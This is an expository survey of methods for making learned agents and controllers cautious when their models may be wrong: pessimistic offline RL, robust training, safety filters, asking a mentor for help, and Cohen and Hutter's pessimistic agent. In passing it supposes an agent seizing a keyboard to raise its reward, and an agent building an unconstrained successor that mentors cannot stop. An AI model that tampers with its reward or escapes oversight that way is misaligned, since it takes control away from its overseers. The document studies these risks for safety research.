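A warning helps only if it leads the agent to act better than it otherwise would have. Designers can make a learned agent cautious during training, so that it always acts as if its model might be wrong. They can also use a warning signal to turn on caution during use.

Suppose b in the running example has been 1 but may jump to 3.5, for example if someone fits a much stronger motor. One controller always uses a gain of 0.4. Another uses 0.618 until a prediction is badly wrong, then drops to 0.4.

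| Controller | Total cost from an error of 10, b still 1 | Total cost from an error of 10, b now 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.618 throughout | 162 | Infinite |
| Gain 0.4 throughout | 181 | 138 |
| Gain 0.618, then 0.4 after a large miss | 162 | 325 |

Built-in caution raises the loss by 12 percent while nothing changes, but it works without any warning. Triggered caution avoids that extra loss, but it starts only after one bad step has taken the state from 10 to -11.6. Both designs also depend on somebody having guessed that a lower gain would be the right response. If b had fallen to 0.5, the best gain would have been higher, at 0.781.

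### A price on uncertain predictions

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent can't collect new data to find out which actions its model overrates. A common remedy is to train it on

penalised reward = predicted reward - λ × estimated model error.

MOPO, a method from 2020, does this with an error estimate from an ensemble of models. MOReL, from the same year, ends a simulated run with a large penalty once the models disagree by more than a threshold.

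Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup along a familiar path, with a predicted reward of 6 and an estimated error of 0.5, or take a shortcut it has rarely tried, with a predicted reward of 8 and an estimated error of 3. It chooses the option with the higher score, which is the predicted reward minus λ times the estimated error. With λ = 0.5, the familiar path scores 5.75 and the shortcut scores 6.5, so the arm takes the shortcut. With λ = 1, the scores are 5.5 and 5, so it takes the familiar path. The score is a guaranteed minimum if the true reward never falls short of the prediction by more than λ times the estimated error. But if both predictions are right, the arm receives 2 points less by taking the familiar path.

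The penalty can raise or lower the feedback gain. In the running example, suppose λ is 1 and the estimated error is x², because all the data come from near the target. The cost per step becomes 2x² + u², and the best gain rises from 0.618 to 0.732. If the estimated error is u² instead, because the data contain only small actions, the cost becomes x² + 2u² and the best gain falls to 0.5. Whether an agent that is pessimistic in this sense corrects harder or more gently therefore depends on which states and actions its data cover.

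How well the penalty works depends on how accurate the error estimate is. If a new gripper lets cups slip on the familiar path, the estimated error there stays at 0.5 and the arm keeps choosing that path.

### Training against several versions of the world

Designers who know what may change can simulate it. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, did this for nine simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The agent practised in one version of each task. At every step, the learning algorithm also worked out where the agent's action would have led in three versions, with different pole lengths for example. It then learned from the worst one:

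target value = reward + γ × the lowest value among the three next states,

where γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight.

In tests on task versions left out of training, including poles of 2.0 to 2.2 metres, the robust agents earned more reward than ordinary ones in all nine tasks. In the two tasks that Mankowitz and colleagues studied more closely, the robust agents lost little reward in the original version. Extra data don't seem to explain the advantage. An ordinary agent with three times as many practice episodes did no better, and an agent that averaged its learning over the three versions did clearly worse than the robust one.

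Mankowitz and colleagues had foreseen the kind of shift, though not its exact size. In a task where the agent swings up a pendulum, they trained with lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres and tested with lengths of 1.5 to 1.7 metres. Performance improved as they moved the longest training length closer to the test lengths. The rewards they report don't show whether the robust agents corrected harder or did less. The method may guard against more than it needs to, because the worst case can be a different pendulum length at every step.

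### Risk aversion without a forecast

An agent can also learn to guard against bad luck in general, without a list of the changes it might face. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) tested this in a small delivery game. Items appear at random on a grid of 25 cells. The agent earns 15 points for each item it brings to a fixed cell and loses 1 point per move. After training, the researchers changed where items tend to appear, using eleven patterns the agent had not seen.

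The agent's objective is the risk-sensitive objective from control theory, with rewards in place of costs and β = -θ, so a negative β means risk aversion. For normally distributed rewards, it equals the average reward plus β/2 times the variance. A policy with an average reward of 12 and a variance of 4 therefore scores 11 when β = -0.5, which is better than a guaranteed reward of 10, but scores 8 when β = -2, which is worse.

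Enders and colleagues compared each agent with a simple rule that always goes for the most profitable item. They scored each agent's improvement over this rule as a share of what an agent trained on the new pattern achieved.

| Training method | Share of the achievable improvement after the shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% |
| Risk-averse, best setting (β = -2) | 53% |
| Bonus for varied actions, best setting | 60% |
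| At least 40% of training items placed at random | 60 to 80% |

Beyond β = -2, more risk aversion worsened performance after the shift until it collapsed. An agent that never moves always scores zero, and a sufficiently risk-averse objective ranks that above any policy that sometimes loses points. But the algorithm's derivation assumes that β is close to zero, and learning became unstable at the extreme settings, so caution alone may not explain the collapse. Without a shift, moderate risk aversion improved scores on the original pattern.

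The simpler methods worked better on the new patterns. Risk aversion penalises variation that the agent meets in training, so it protects against a new pattern only indirectly. Placing items at random imitates the shift, but it requires a simulator and some idea of what will change. The bonus for varied actions needs neither, but it lowered performance on the original pattern. The risk-averse agent scored higher overall whenever that pattern counted for at least 37 percent of the score.

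### When distrust of the model outweighs an obstacle

Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, gave a small wheeled robot a model that they had trained on deliberately biased position data. For each action, their method considers every model within a certain relative entropy of the trained one. This limit is the ambiguity radius, and it can differ between actions. The robot then picks an action at random, with a probability proportional to

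exp(-(action cost + ambiguity radius + worst-case cost of what follows)).

The robust robot reached its goal in every run without hitting an obstacle, while an agent that ignored ambiguity crashed unless the shortest path happened to be clear. The robust robot chose a different route rather than stopping, asking or making stronger corrections.

Then the researchers made the radius 50 percent larger, and the robot drove into an obstacle. The ambiguity was lowest at the goal, so the larger radius favoured heading straight there, and avoiding uncertainty became more important than avoiding the obstacle. Suppose an obstacle makes the penalty for the direct route 10 higher than for a detour, and the detour's radius is 8 larger. The robot takes the detour 88 percent of the time. If both radii are 50 percent larger, the difference between them is 12, and the robot takes the direct route 88 percent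 of the time.

In these experiments the researchers created the bias themselves and set the radius by hand. Shafiei and colleagues also tested a simulated four-legged walker. The robust agent never reached a failure state in 30 runs, while the version with a radius of zero did so in 6 percent of runs, or about two. That difference could easily be luck, but the robust agent's average reward was also clearly higher than that of every alternative.

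### Asking for help and driving slower

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, wanted an agent to work out for itself what caution means in a given task. Their first agent learned from 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label earned 0, and an eleventh action, which stood for asking for help, always earned 0.25. The researchers then showed the agent letters and pictures of clothing, for which no digit label was correct.

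An ordinary agent with a single network to predict rewards asked for help on less than 2 percent of the clothing. The most cautious agent repeatedly drew 20 networks from a collection of 2,000 and improved its policy against the one that gave it the lowest score. If 19 networks predict a reward of 0.9 for labelling a boot "seven" and one predicts 0.1, this agent asks for help, because the reward for asking is 0.25. It asked for help on 89 percent of the clothing, 68 percent of the letters and 2 percent of the familiar digits. The letters it labelled were mostly ones that look like digits, such as o and s.

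Those figures come from planning for one picture at a time. When the agent planned for all the clothing pictures at once, it asked for help on only 29 percent of them, because it then guarded against the network that was worst on average across the pictures. The robust agents were also no more cautious than the others when they were trained on 1 percent of the training images with slightly noisy rewards, because they hadn't yet learned that asking for help gives a steady reward.

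In another version, a mark in the image showed whether help was available. Asking for help earned 0.05 if it was available and lost 1.22 if it wasn't. A blind guess lost 0.1 on average whatever the label, but higher digits carried larger possible gains and losses. The robust agents often asked when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose labels with smaller possible gains and losses.

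Their driving agent earned a point for every space it moved along a two-lane road and lost points equal to twice its speed when it hit an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they appeared on the road, ordinary agents drove at full speed almost all the time, while the more robust agents drove slower and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the more robust agents' reward networks had extended the penalty for collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, which they could not have done if the training had included no collisions.

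The agents had never encountered these situations, but the shift was mild in that Mohammedalamen and colleagues assume the agent knows what its actions do and is unsure only about the rewards. They motivate their work with a car that encounters snow for the first time and may lose traction. Under their assumption, the agent could learn to slow down because snow looks unfamiliar, but not because the brakes have become weaker.

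A robot can use a language model's scores in a similar way to decide when to ask for help. In *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), Ren and colleagues had a language model propose several next steps for a robot and score them. Conformal prediction uses calibration data to set a threshold, and the robot asks a person if more than one step scores above it. Suppose somebody says "put the cup on the shelf" when there are two cups on the table, and the threshold is 0.3. If the steps for the two cups score 0.5 and 0.45, the robot asks which cup to move. If they score 0.9 and 0.05, it moves the cup with the higher score. This works well for ambiguous instructions like those in the calibration data. After a shift, however, the model might give a wrong step a score of 0.9, and the robot would act without asking.

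### Filters that overrule the policy

A safety filter checks each action a policy proposes, without changing the policy itself. In recent robots, a world model predicts the internal state that the action would lead to. A learned function V then estimates how far from failure the robot would stay if it acted as safely as possible from there on. If V is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over.

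The filter learns V inside the world model, so errors in the model carry over to the filter. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of two forbidden areas. When the car's planned path entered that area, the world model wrongly predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot. Their filter, UNISafe, therefore also counts strong disagreement in an ensemble as a failure. Its safety margin is the smaller of the distance from known failures and a multiple of (threshold - disagreement). The fallback then steers away from unfamiliar predictions as well as known dangers.

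However, an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car crossed a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement in UNISafe's ensemble stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal base their own filter on observed errors. After each step, it measures the distance between the internal state that the model predicted and the one it infers from the new camera image. It uses these distances to set a radius, then evaluates the next action by the lowest V within that radius of the predicted state. Suppose the predicted state has a V of 0.3, V can fall by 0.1 per unit of distance, and the threshold is 0.15. A radius of 0.5 gives a lowest V of 0.25, so the action goes ahead, but a radius of 2 gives 0.1, so the fallback takes over. The target is for 20 percent of errors to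 exceed the radius. Each time an error does, the filter raises the share of past errors that the radius must cover by 4 percentage points; otherwise, it lowers that share by 1 point.

On the slippery patch, the errors jumped and the filter steered the car away in time, even though the designers hadn't trained it for slippery ground. But the filter could respond only after the car had started to slide, so an obstacle at the edge of the patch might have been too close to avoid.

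Cao and Bansal also simulated an arm that puts a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The shifts were delayed camera images and a world model that ran at the wrong speed. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the two remaining filters. UNISafe's ensemble therefore reacted too much in this task, although it had reacted too little in the other one.

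In 480 runs on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures when the arm jerked unexpectedly. When the camera images were ten steps late, the best competing method prevented half as many failures as the new filter. These runs replayed recorded movements, so they don't show whether the robot could have finished its task after an intervention.

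The accompanying guarantee is weak. With the settings for the real arm, it allows the prediction error to exceed the radius in 45 percent of steps, even over a very long run, and it holds with 75 percent probability. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs.

### The same surprise, the opposite response

Cao and Bansal treat a large gap between prediction and observation as evidence that the model is wrong, whereas the driving agents of Zollicoffer and colleagues treat nearly the same signal as evidence that the sensor is wrong.

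Dropping the surprising input amounts to using less feedback. The researchers had foreseen the kinds of sensor fault they tested, but they didn't tell the agent which one it would meet. With a single camera, performance depended more on how many images were corrupted than on how badly, which makes sense for an agent that has to rely on memory when it rejects an image. Its predictions drift from reality while it does this, so it resets its internal state when it next accepts an image.

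If the physics has changed, this response is unsuitable because the agent needs feedback to remove the errors its inaccurate model leaves. Cao and Bansal's filter would be needlessly cautious if a smear on the lens made a good model look wrong. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest using the protected internal state to make a conservative manoeuvre, such as pulling over. This is sensible when the agent can't tell whether its model or its sensor has failed, as long as it can still see well enough to pull over.

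### What happens after the filter steps in

A fallback doesn't require the agent to know why its predictions failed. The agent should lower its gain for a delayed camera and raise it for a heavy cup, but stopping may be safe in both cases. However, the fallback has to keep working after the shift. In both UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter, the fallback is another policy that learned inside the same world model. If the robot's motors have become weaker, the fallback manoeuvre may be too weak as well. In Li's *RSCA*, a planner takes over when an ensemble disagrees, but that planner also uses the ensemble's models.

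The task policy then has to continue from wherever the fallback leaves the robot. Cao and Bansal's arm more often failed to finish its task after a shift, partly because nobody had trained its policy to resume after an interruption. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the general problem. A filter causes its own distribution shift, because changing the robot's actions takes it to states that its training demonstrations don't cover. The paper's remedy is to collect demonstrations that cover more of those states.

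A filter can fail to prevent unsafe runs even when its model is perfect. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested filters that used an exact simulator to look ahead. They raised the share of safe runs in all eight combinations of robot policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination, the share rose from 40.4 to 63.4 percent. Of the 500 runs, 122 changed from unsafe to safe and 7 from safe to unsafe, while more than a third remained unsafe.

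### The price of needless refusals

Filters also interfere when nothing has changed. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured how often this happens, using a simulated ball that had to reach a goal in a maze without touching the walls or a block. Only the camera could detect the block. If the filter refused an action, the ball braked. The researchers calibrated every filter to let through about 2 percent of dangerous actions.

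The filters used different information. One used the world model's internal state. Another did too, but its world model had also learned to predict danger. The last used a separate image network trained only to predict danger.

| Filter | Safe actions refused | Dangers caused by the block let through | Goals reached | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | All | 72% | 48% |
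| Reads the world model | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| Reads a world model that also learned danger | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate network | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |

The first two filters avoided collisions mainly by limiting the ball's progress. They stopped it short of the goal, without a collision, in more than 60 percent of the runs where it could have reached the goal. The separate network prevented most collisions and never stopped the ball from reaching a goal it could have reached.

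The world model discarded almost all information about the block as it learned to predict the ball's movement. Mootz and colleagues tested this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter that used the ordinary world model gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, blocking the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in the other 116.

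They also give a way to measure the problem before anyone builds a filter, which is to group similar internal states and actions into cells and count the safe actions that share a cell with at least one dangerous action. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the dangerous action only by refusing all ten. About 96 percent of safe actions were in such mixed cells for the ordinary world model, and 45 percent for the separate network. The filters in the table make finer distinctions than these cells do, so they refused fewer safe actions, but the separate network still did best.

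Poor information makes a filter refuse more safe actions, and this effect grows as the limit gets stricter. When the researchers lowered the permitted share of dangerous actions from 2 to 0.2 percent, the share of safe actions refused rose from 16 to 28 percent for the filter with the separate network and from 30 to 67 percent for the filter that read the ordinary world model.

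## What can be proved about agents that turn cautious when uncertain?

Researchers chose the shifts used to test the filters and robust training methods. A proof can also cover events nobody thought to test, as long as its assumptions hold. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that should avoid new kinds of disaster even if its designers can't describe them.

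### Planning for the worst of the likely worlds

The agent is an idealised Bayesian learner with a possibly infinite list of world models, each with a posterior probability. At every step, it collects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. A plan's pessimistic value is its lowest expected reward across the collected models, and the agent looks for the plan with the highest pessimistic value. The agent has a mentor, such as a human operator, who can choose an action on its behalf.

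Suppose the software agent that manages servers has a full disk and two commands, A and B. One frees space and earns a reward of 1 each time it runs. The other deletes the only copy of the database, after which every reward is 0. The evidence so far makes it 60 percent likely that A is the safe command.

An agent that maximises expected reward runs A, which has a 40 percent chance of destroying the database. The pessimistic agent also runs A if β is 0.5, because the model in which A is safe has more than half the probability by itself. If β is 0.9, the agent considers both models and each command has a pessimistic value of 0, so it leaves the choice to an engineer. If the engineer runs A and the database survives, the agent can rule out the other model and run A itself from then on, without ever having to find out what B does.

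The agent always defers to the mentor when its pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise, it samples a world model and a mentor model from its posteriors and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin. For example, if values range from 0 to 1 and the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the agent defers 15 percent of the time when the sampled value is 0.9 and its pessimistic value is 0.6.

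### What Cohen and Hutter proved

In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, the agent eventually picks the better one more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

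The safety theorem concerns any event that a program can recognise within the computing limits set for the agent's world models. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least

1 - (1 - β)/(c·w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world. To see where c comes from, imagine a twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until the event happens, the data fit the twin exactly as well as the truth, so the twin's probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the truth's. If β is high enough to keep the twin in play, any action that causes the event has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent will either choose something else or defer.

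The required β can be very close to 1. If w and c are both one in a thousand, a 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with more confidence in the truth. If that raises w to one half, β = 0.999995 is enough.

These results assume that the true world is on the agent's list and the mentor's policy is on a similar list of policies. The assumption is mild if the list contains every computable world, but then nobody can calculate the posterior. A shorter list may leave out the true world, and the agent may then grow confident in a wrong model, as misspecified Bayesian learners do.

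The performance result also has two gaps. It sets no deadline for the agent to catch up with its mentor, and it compares the two from the agent's current state. An agent that has already deleted the database would match its mentor, because neither can earn any reward from that state, so only the safety theorem guards against the deletion.

### Objections to the pessimistic agent

Michael Cohen presented the work on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety (michaelcohen, 2020). He concedes that the agent is "definitely not tractable", that practical approximations might lose the safety guarantees, and that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human.

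Rohin Shah discussed this last point when he wrote about the paper for the Alignment Newsletter. He liked the idea that an AI system could avoid the worst outcomes by not doing drastic things in new situations. But he doubted that a method that uses no information about human values could be safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and still useful enough to replace other AI techniques. He wrote that the agent might always defer if β is high.

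The theorem rules out deferring forever at any β below 1. But it doesn't limit how long the agent can defer, so the wait could be longer than anyone would accept.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with β = 0.99 could still be useful. People often fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain, so an agent that did exploit them could outperform people. According to the forum post, a lower β may still prevent some disasters. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. Seizing the keyboard would increase its reward only in the second case. If β is high enough that the agent considers both possibilities, it gains nothing by seizing the keyboard. To make the approach tractable, michaelcohen suggests training an adversary to search for a simple world model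 that fits past data but makes the agent's plan look bad.

### A simpler agent with more to lose

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst-case calculation with a change to the rewards. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of -L is possible. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to -1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2 percent chance of receiving -L forever is enough to trigger a takeover. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them, and these random takeovers become less frequent over time.

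Unlike the 2020 proof, this one gives a rate. The number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows slightly faster than the two-thirds power of the total number of steps. The proof also shows that the agent never causes an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. The same guarantee for an event whose shortest program is ten bits longer therefore requires an L about a thousand times as large.

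A larger L also raises the upper limit on the expected number of safety handovers. This limit is L/(1 - γ) × ln(1/w), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 0.001, it is about 690,000 handovers.

This agent isn't computable either. It treats good and bad novelty alike, so it would also avoid a success that no mentor could achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without these constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

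### One trap and one question

Is the mentor really necessary? In the example with the full disk, suppose the agent has 1,000 steps and follows its best guess.

| What the agent can do | Reward over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Guess A, and deletion is permanent | 1,000 or 0, on average 600 |
| Guess A, and somebody restores the database after every step | 1,000 or 999 |
| Ask the engineer once | 1,000 |
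| Leave the disk alone | 0 |

A wrong guess loses one step if somebody can restore the database, but if deletion is permanent, the average loss is 400, and with 10,000 steps it would be 4,000. Dual control's test actions don't help, because the test itself may delete the database. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and argues that most learning theory avoids it by assuming that an agent can recover from any error.

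Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often an agent must ask a mentor for help. At each step the agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks. Its score is the probability of getting through every step without a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities for the individual steps. Small risks therefore add up, as they did over the 20 untested edits.

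The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that following advice from one situation in another adds at most a fixed amount of risk per unit of distance between the two.

Even so, in the worst case an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action chosen at random. An agent with a million steps and 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If the added risk is at most 1 per unit of distance, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But about 450,000 wrong actions reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to roughly 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would never have caused one.

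The proof of success therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. The algorithm runs an ordinary learner, which keeps the number of mistakes small. Before acting, the algorithm checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a nearby situation. If not, it asks the mentor. This check limits how dangerous each remaining mistake can be. As the number of steps grows, the agent becomes nearly as safe as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

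The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world with traps and no resets. It compares the total reward of an agent and a mentor who start in the same place and then act separately, so if the agent falls into a trap on the first step, the lost reward counts against it at every later step. The agent's average shortfall per step still approaches zero.

The limit on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the limit is about 3 percent of the first million steps with one dimension and 53 percent with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

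### When nobody is there to ask

An agent without a mentor may still be able to refuse to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) give such an agent a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step, the agent either follows the policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, or does nothing and earns 0. Their algorithm experiments only within a trusted region around the familiar situations. If new situations keep coming from one fixed distribution, the agent's average loss compared with perfect choices approaches zero.

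Standard learning algorithms begin by trying every action. Liaw and Plaut prove that when extreme situations are common enough, a single blind try can have an infinite expected loss. But caution can't help if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose each is 1,000 units from anything the agent knows, and rewards can change by up to 1 per unit. Acting might earn 1 at each of 1,000 steps or lose 999 at the first, so the agent risks about as much by trying once as by never trying.

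Doing nothing also has to be safe. In the system whose error doubles at every step, it isn't.

### Error bars from data

Control engineers can do without a mentor if they know more about the system. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, developed Coarse-ID control for systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and unknown coefficients. It has three steps:

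1. Run a few trials with random actions and fit a model to the results.
2. Estimate how far the fitted model could be from the truth.
3. Design a controller that works for every model within that distance.

Benjamin Recht, one of the group, illustrates the method with a made-up data centre. Without cooling, each rack's excess temperature grows by about 1 percent per step, and the designer heavily penalises electricity use. Recht points out in *Coarse-ID Control* that a fitted model may wrongly show a rack cooling by itself. A controller that relies on this estimate may use too little cooling, causing the data centre to catch fire.

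Suppose the temperature error of a single rack follows x(t+1) = 1.01x(t) + u(t), with a cost of x² + 1000u² per step. A designer who knew this would choose a gain of 0.042. A designer who estimated the coefficient as 0.95 would choose 0.0089, and the real error would then grow by about 0.1 percent per step without limit. If the designer allows for any coefficient from 0.88 to 1.02, the gain with the lowest worst-case cost is 0.056, more than six times the gain based on the wrong estimate. The conservative controller cools harder because the uncertainty is about how fast the error grows.

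In Recht's simulations, controllers that treated the estimated model as exact often failed to stabilise the system, while the robust ones succeeded. The robust controllers worked almost as well when the error bars came from repeatedly refitting the model to simulated data as when Recht supplied the true error. Methods that learned a controller without a model did worse even with ten times as much data. The proof requires the number of observations to be proportional to the total number of state variables and control inputs.

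The guarantee holds only if the true system lies inside the error bars. The error bars cover errors in the coefficients of a linear equation, and Recht lists nonlinear systems as an open problem. Error bars that are too wide can also leave the designer with no controller, as in the uncertainty threshold principle. And because the controller is designed after the trials, the system must first withstand some random actions.

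### A limit on how far reality can drift

Coarse-ID control finishes learning before it starts to control. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) instead presents L1 distributionally robust adaptive control, which adds a layer that adapts while the system runs. A designer first plans for a nominal system, the best available model. The adaptive layer then keeps the real system close to the nominal one despite model errors and random disturbances.

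Under the guarantee, the whole probability distribution of the real system's states stays within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the nominal one at every moment. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that this distance is at most 10 cm for a drone's position, and that the nominal drone always stays at least 1 metre from a wall. At any given moment, the real drone then has at most a 10 percent chance of having reached the wall. A designer who needs a smaller risk can plan a path further from the wall.

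Earlier guarantees often held only if every disturbance stayed below some maximum, or if the unknown part of the model had a known form with a few unknown numbers. Gahlawat and colleagues call the first condition overly conservative and the second hard to verify. Their method allows random disturbances with no maximum size, in systems described by stochastic differential equations. It still has to assume something about how strong the forces missing from the model can be, because if they could be arbitrarily strong, nobody could state the width of the band before the flight.

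This layer, like the one that stiffened Cufino's robot, only corrects deviations from the plan, so it doesn't help if the plan itself is dangerous.

### Four assumptions compared

| Method | Who supplies the uncertainty set? | Is there a safe fallback? | Must errors be reversible? | Does the agent keep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | The designer lists the models, and data set their probabilities | A mentor | No | Yes |
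| Golden Handcuffs | A prior over all computable worlds | One or more mentors | No | Yes |
| Asking for help | The designer, through a class of policies and a measure of distance | A mentor | No | Yes, from the mentor's answers |
| Abstaining | The designer, through a limit on how fast rewards change | Doing nothing | No | Yes, in a trusted region |
| Coarse-ID control | Data, for an equation of known form | None required | During the trials | No |
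| L1-DRAC | The designer, through the nominal model and limits on its errors | None required | No | It adapts its corrections |

Every method in the table that lets an agent learn what to do in a world with traps relies on a mentor or on safe inaction. The two methods from control theory need neither, but their designers must know much more about the system's equations.

### Too strong for general agents?

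A general agent may work on problems where no person knows which action is safe. A mentor who is safe when acting alone may also not be safe after taking over from the agent, because, as Ebtekar and Cohen note, the mentor inherits whatever situation other policies have created. Their guarantee assumes that mentors never cause the disaster themselves.

Distance from past situations also doesn't reflect changes that the agent doesn't observe, so the robot arm wouldn't ask for help when its gripper is replaced. The theory of asking for help excludes this case by assuming that the agent observes the full state. Cohen and Hutter's world models can depend on the entire history, so they can include a world where the gripper changes, but the agent considers that world when planning only if β is high enough.

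However, engineers have never been able to prove that a real aircraft matches their equations. They measure it, add a margin, test it, and forbid pilots to fly outside the tested speeds and loads. Gahlawat and colleagues report that the L1 controllers their method builds on have flown on a Learjet and on a small-scale NASA model of a transport aircraft. Mentors also exist in practice. Plaut and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who supervises a medical AI and a driver who can take over from a robotic vehicle. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

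A designer could treat the robot arm in the same way. If the arm handles only cups from one table, and a scale rejects any cup over a kilogram, a few numbers describe each situation and somebody can check the error bars. But testing gives weaker assurance than a proof. After 3,000 independent runs without an accident, the designer can be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 0.1 percent per run. At a risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 runs is still 63 percent.

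The tests also apply only within the limits the designer enforces. A designer can use a scale to keep heavy cups away from the arm. Such limits are harder to set for a software agent that can run any command on a computer, because the agent can create situations that nobody has tested.
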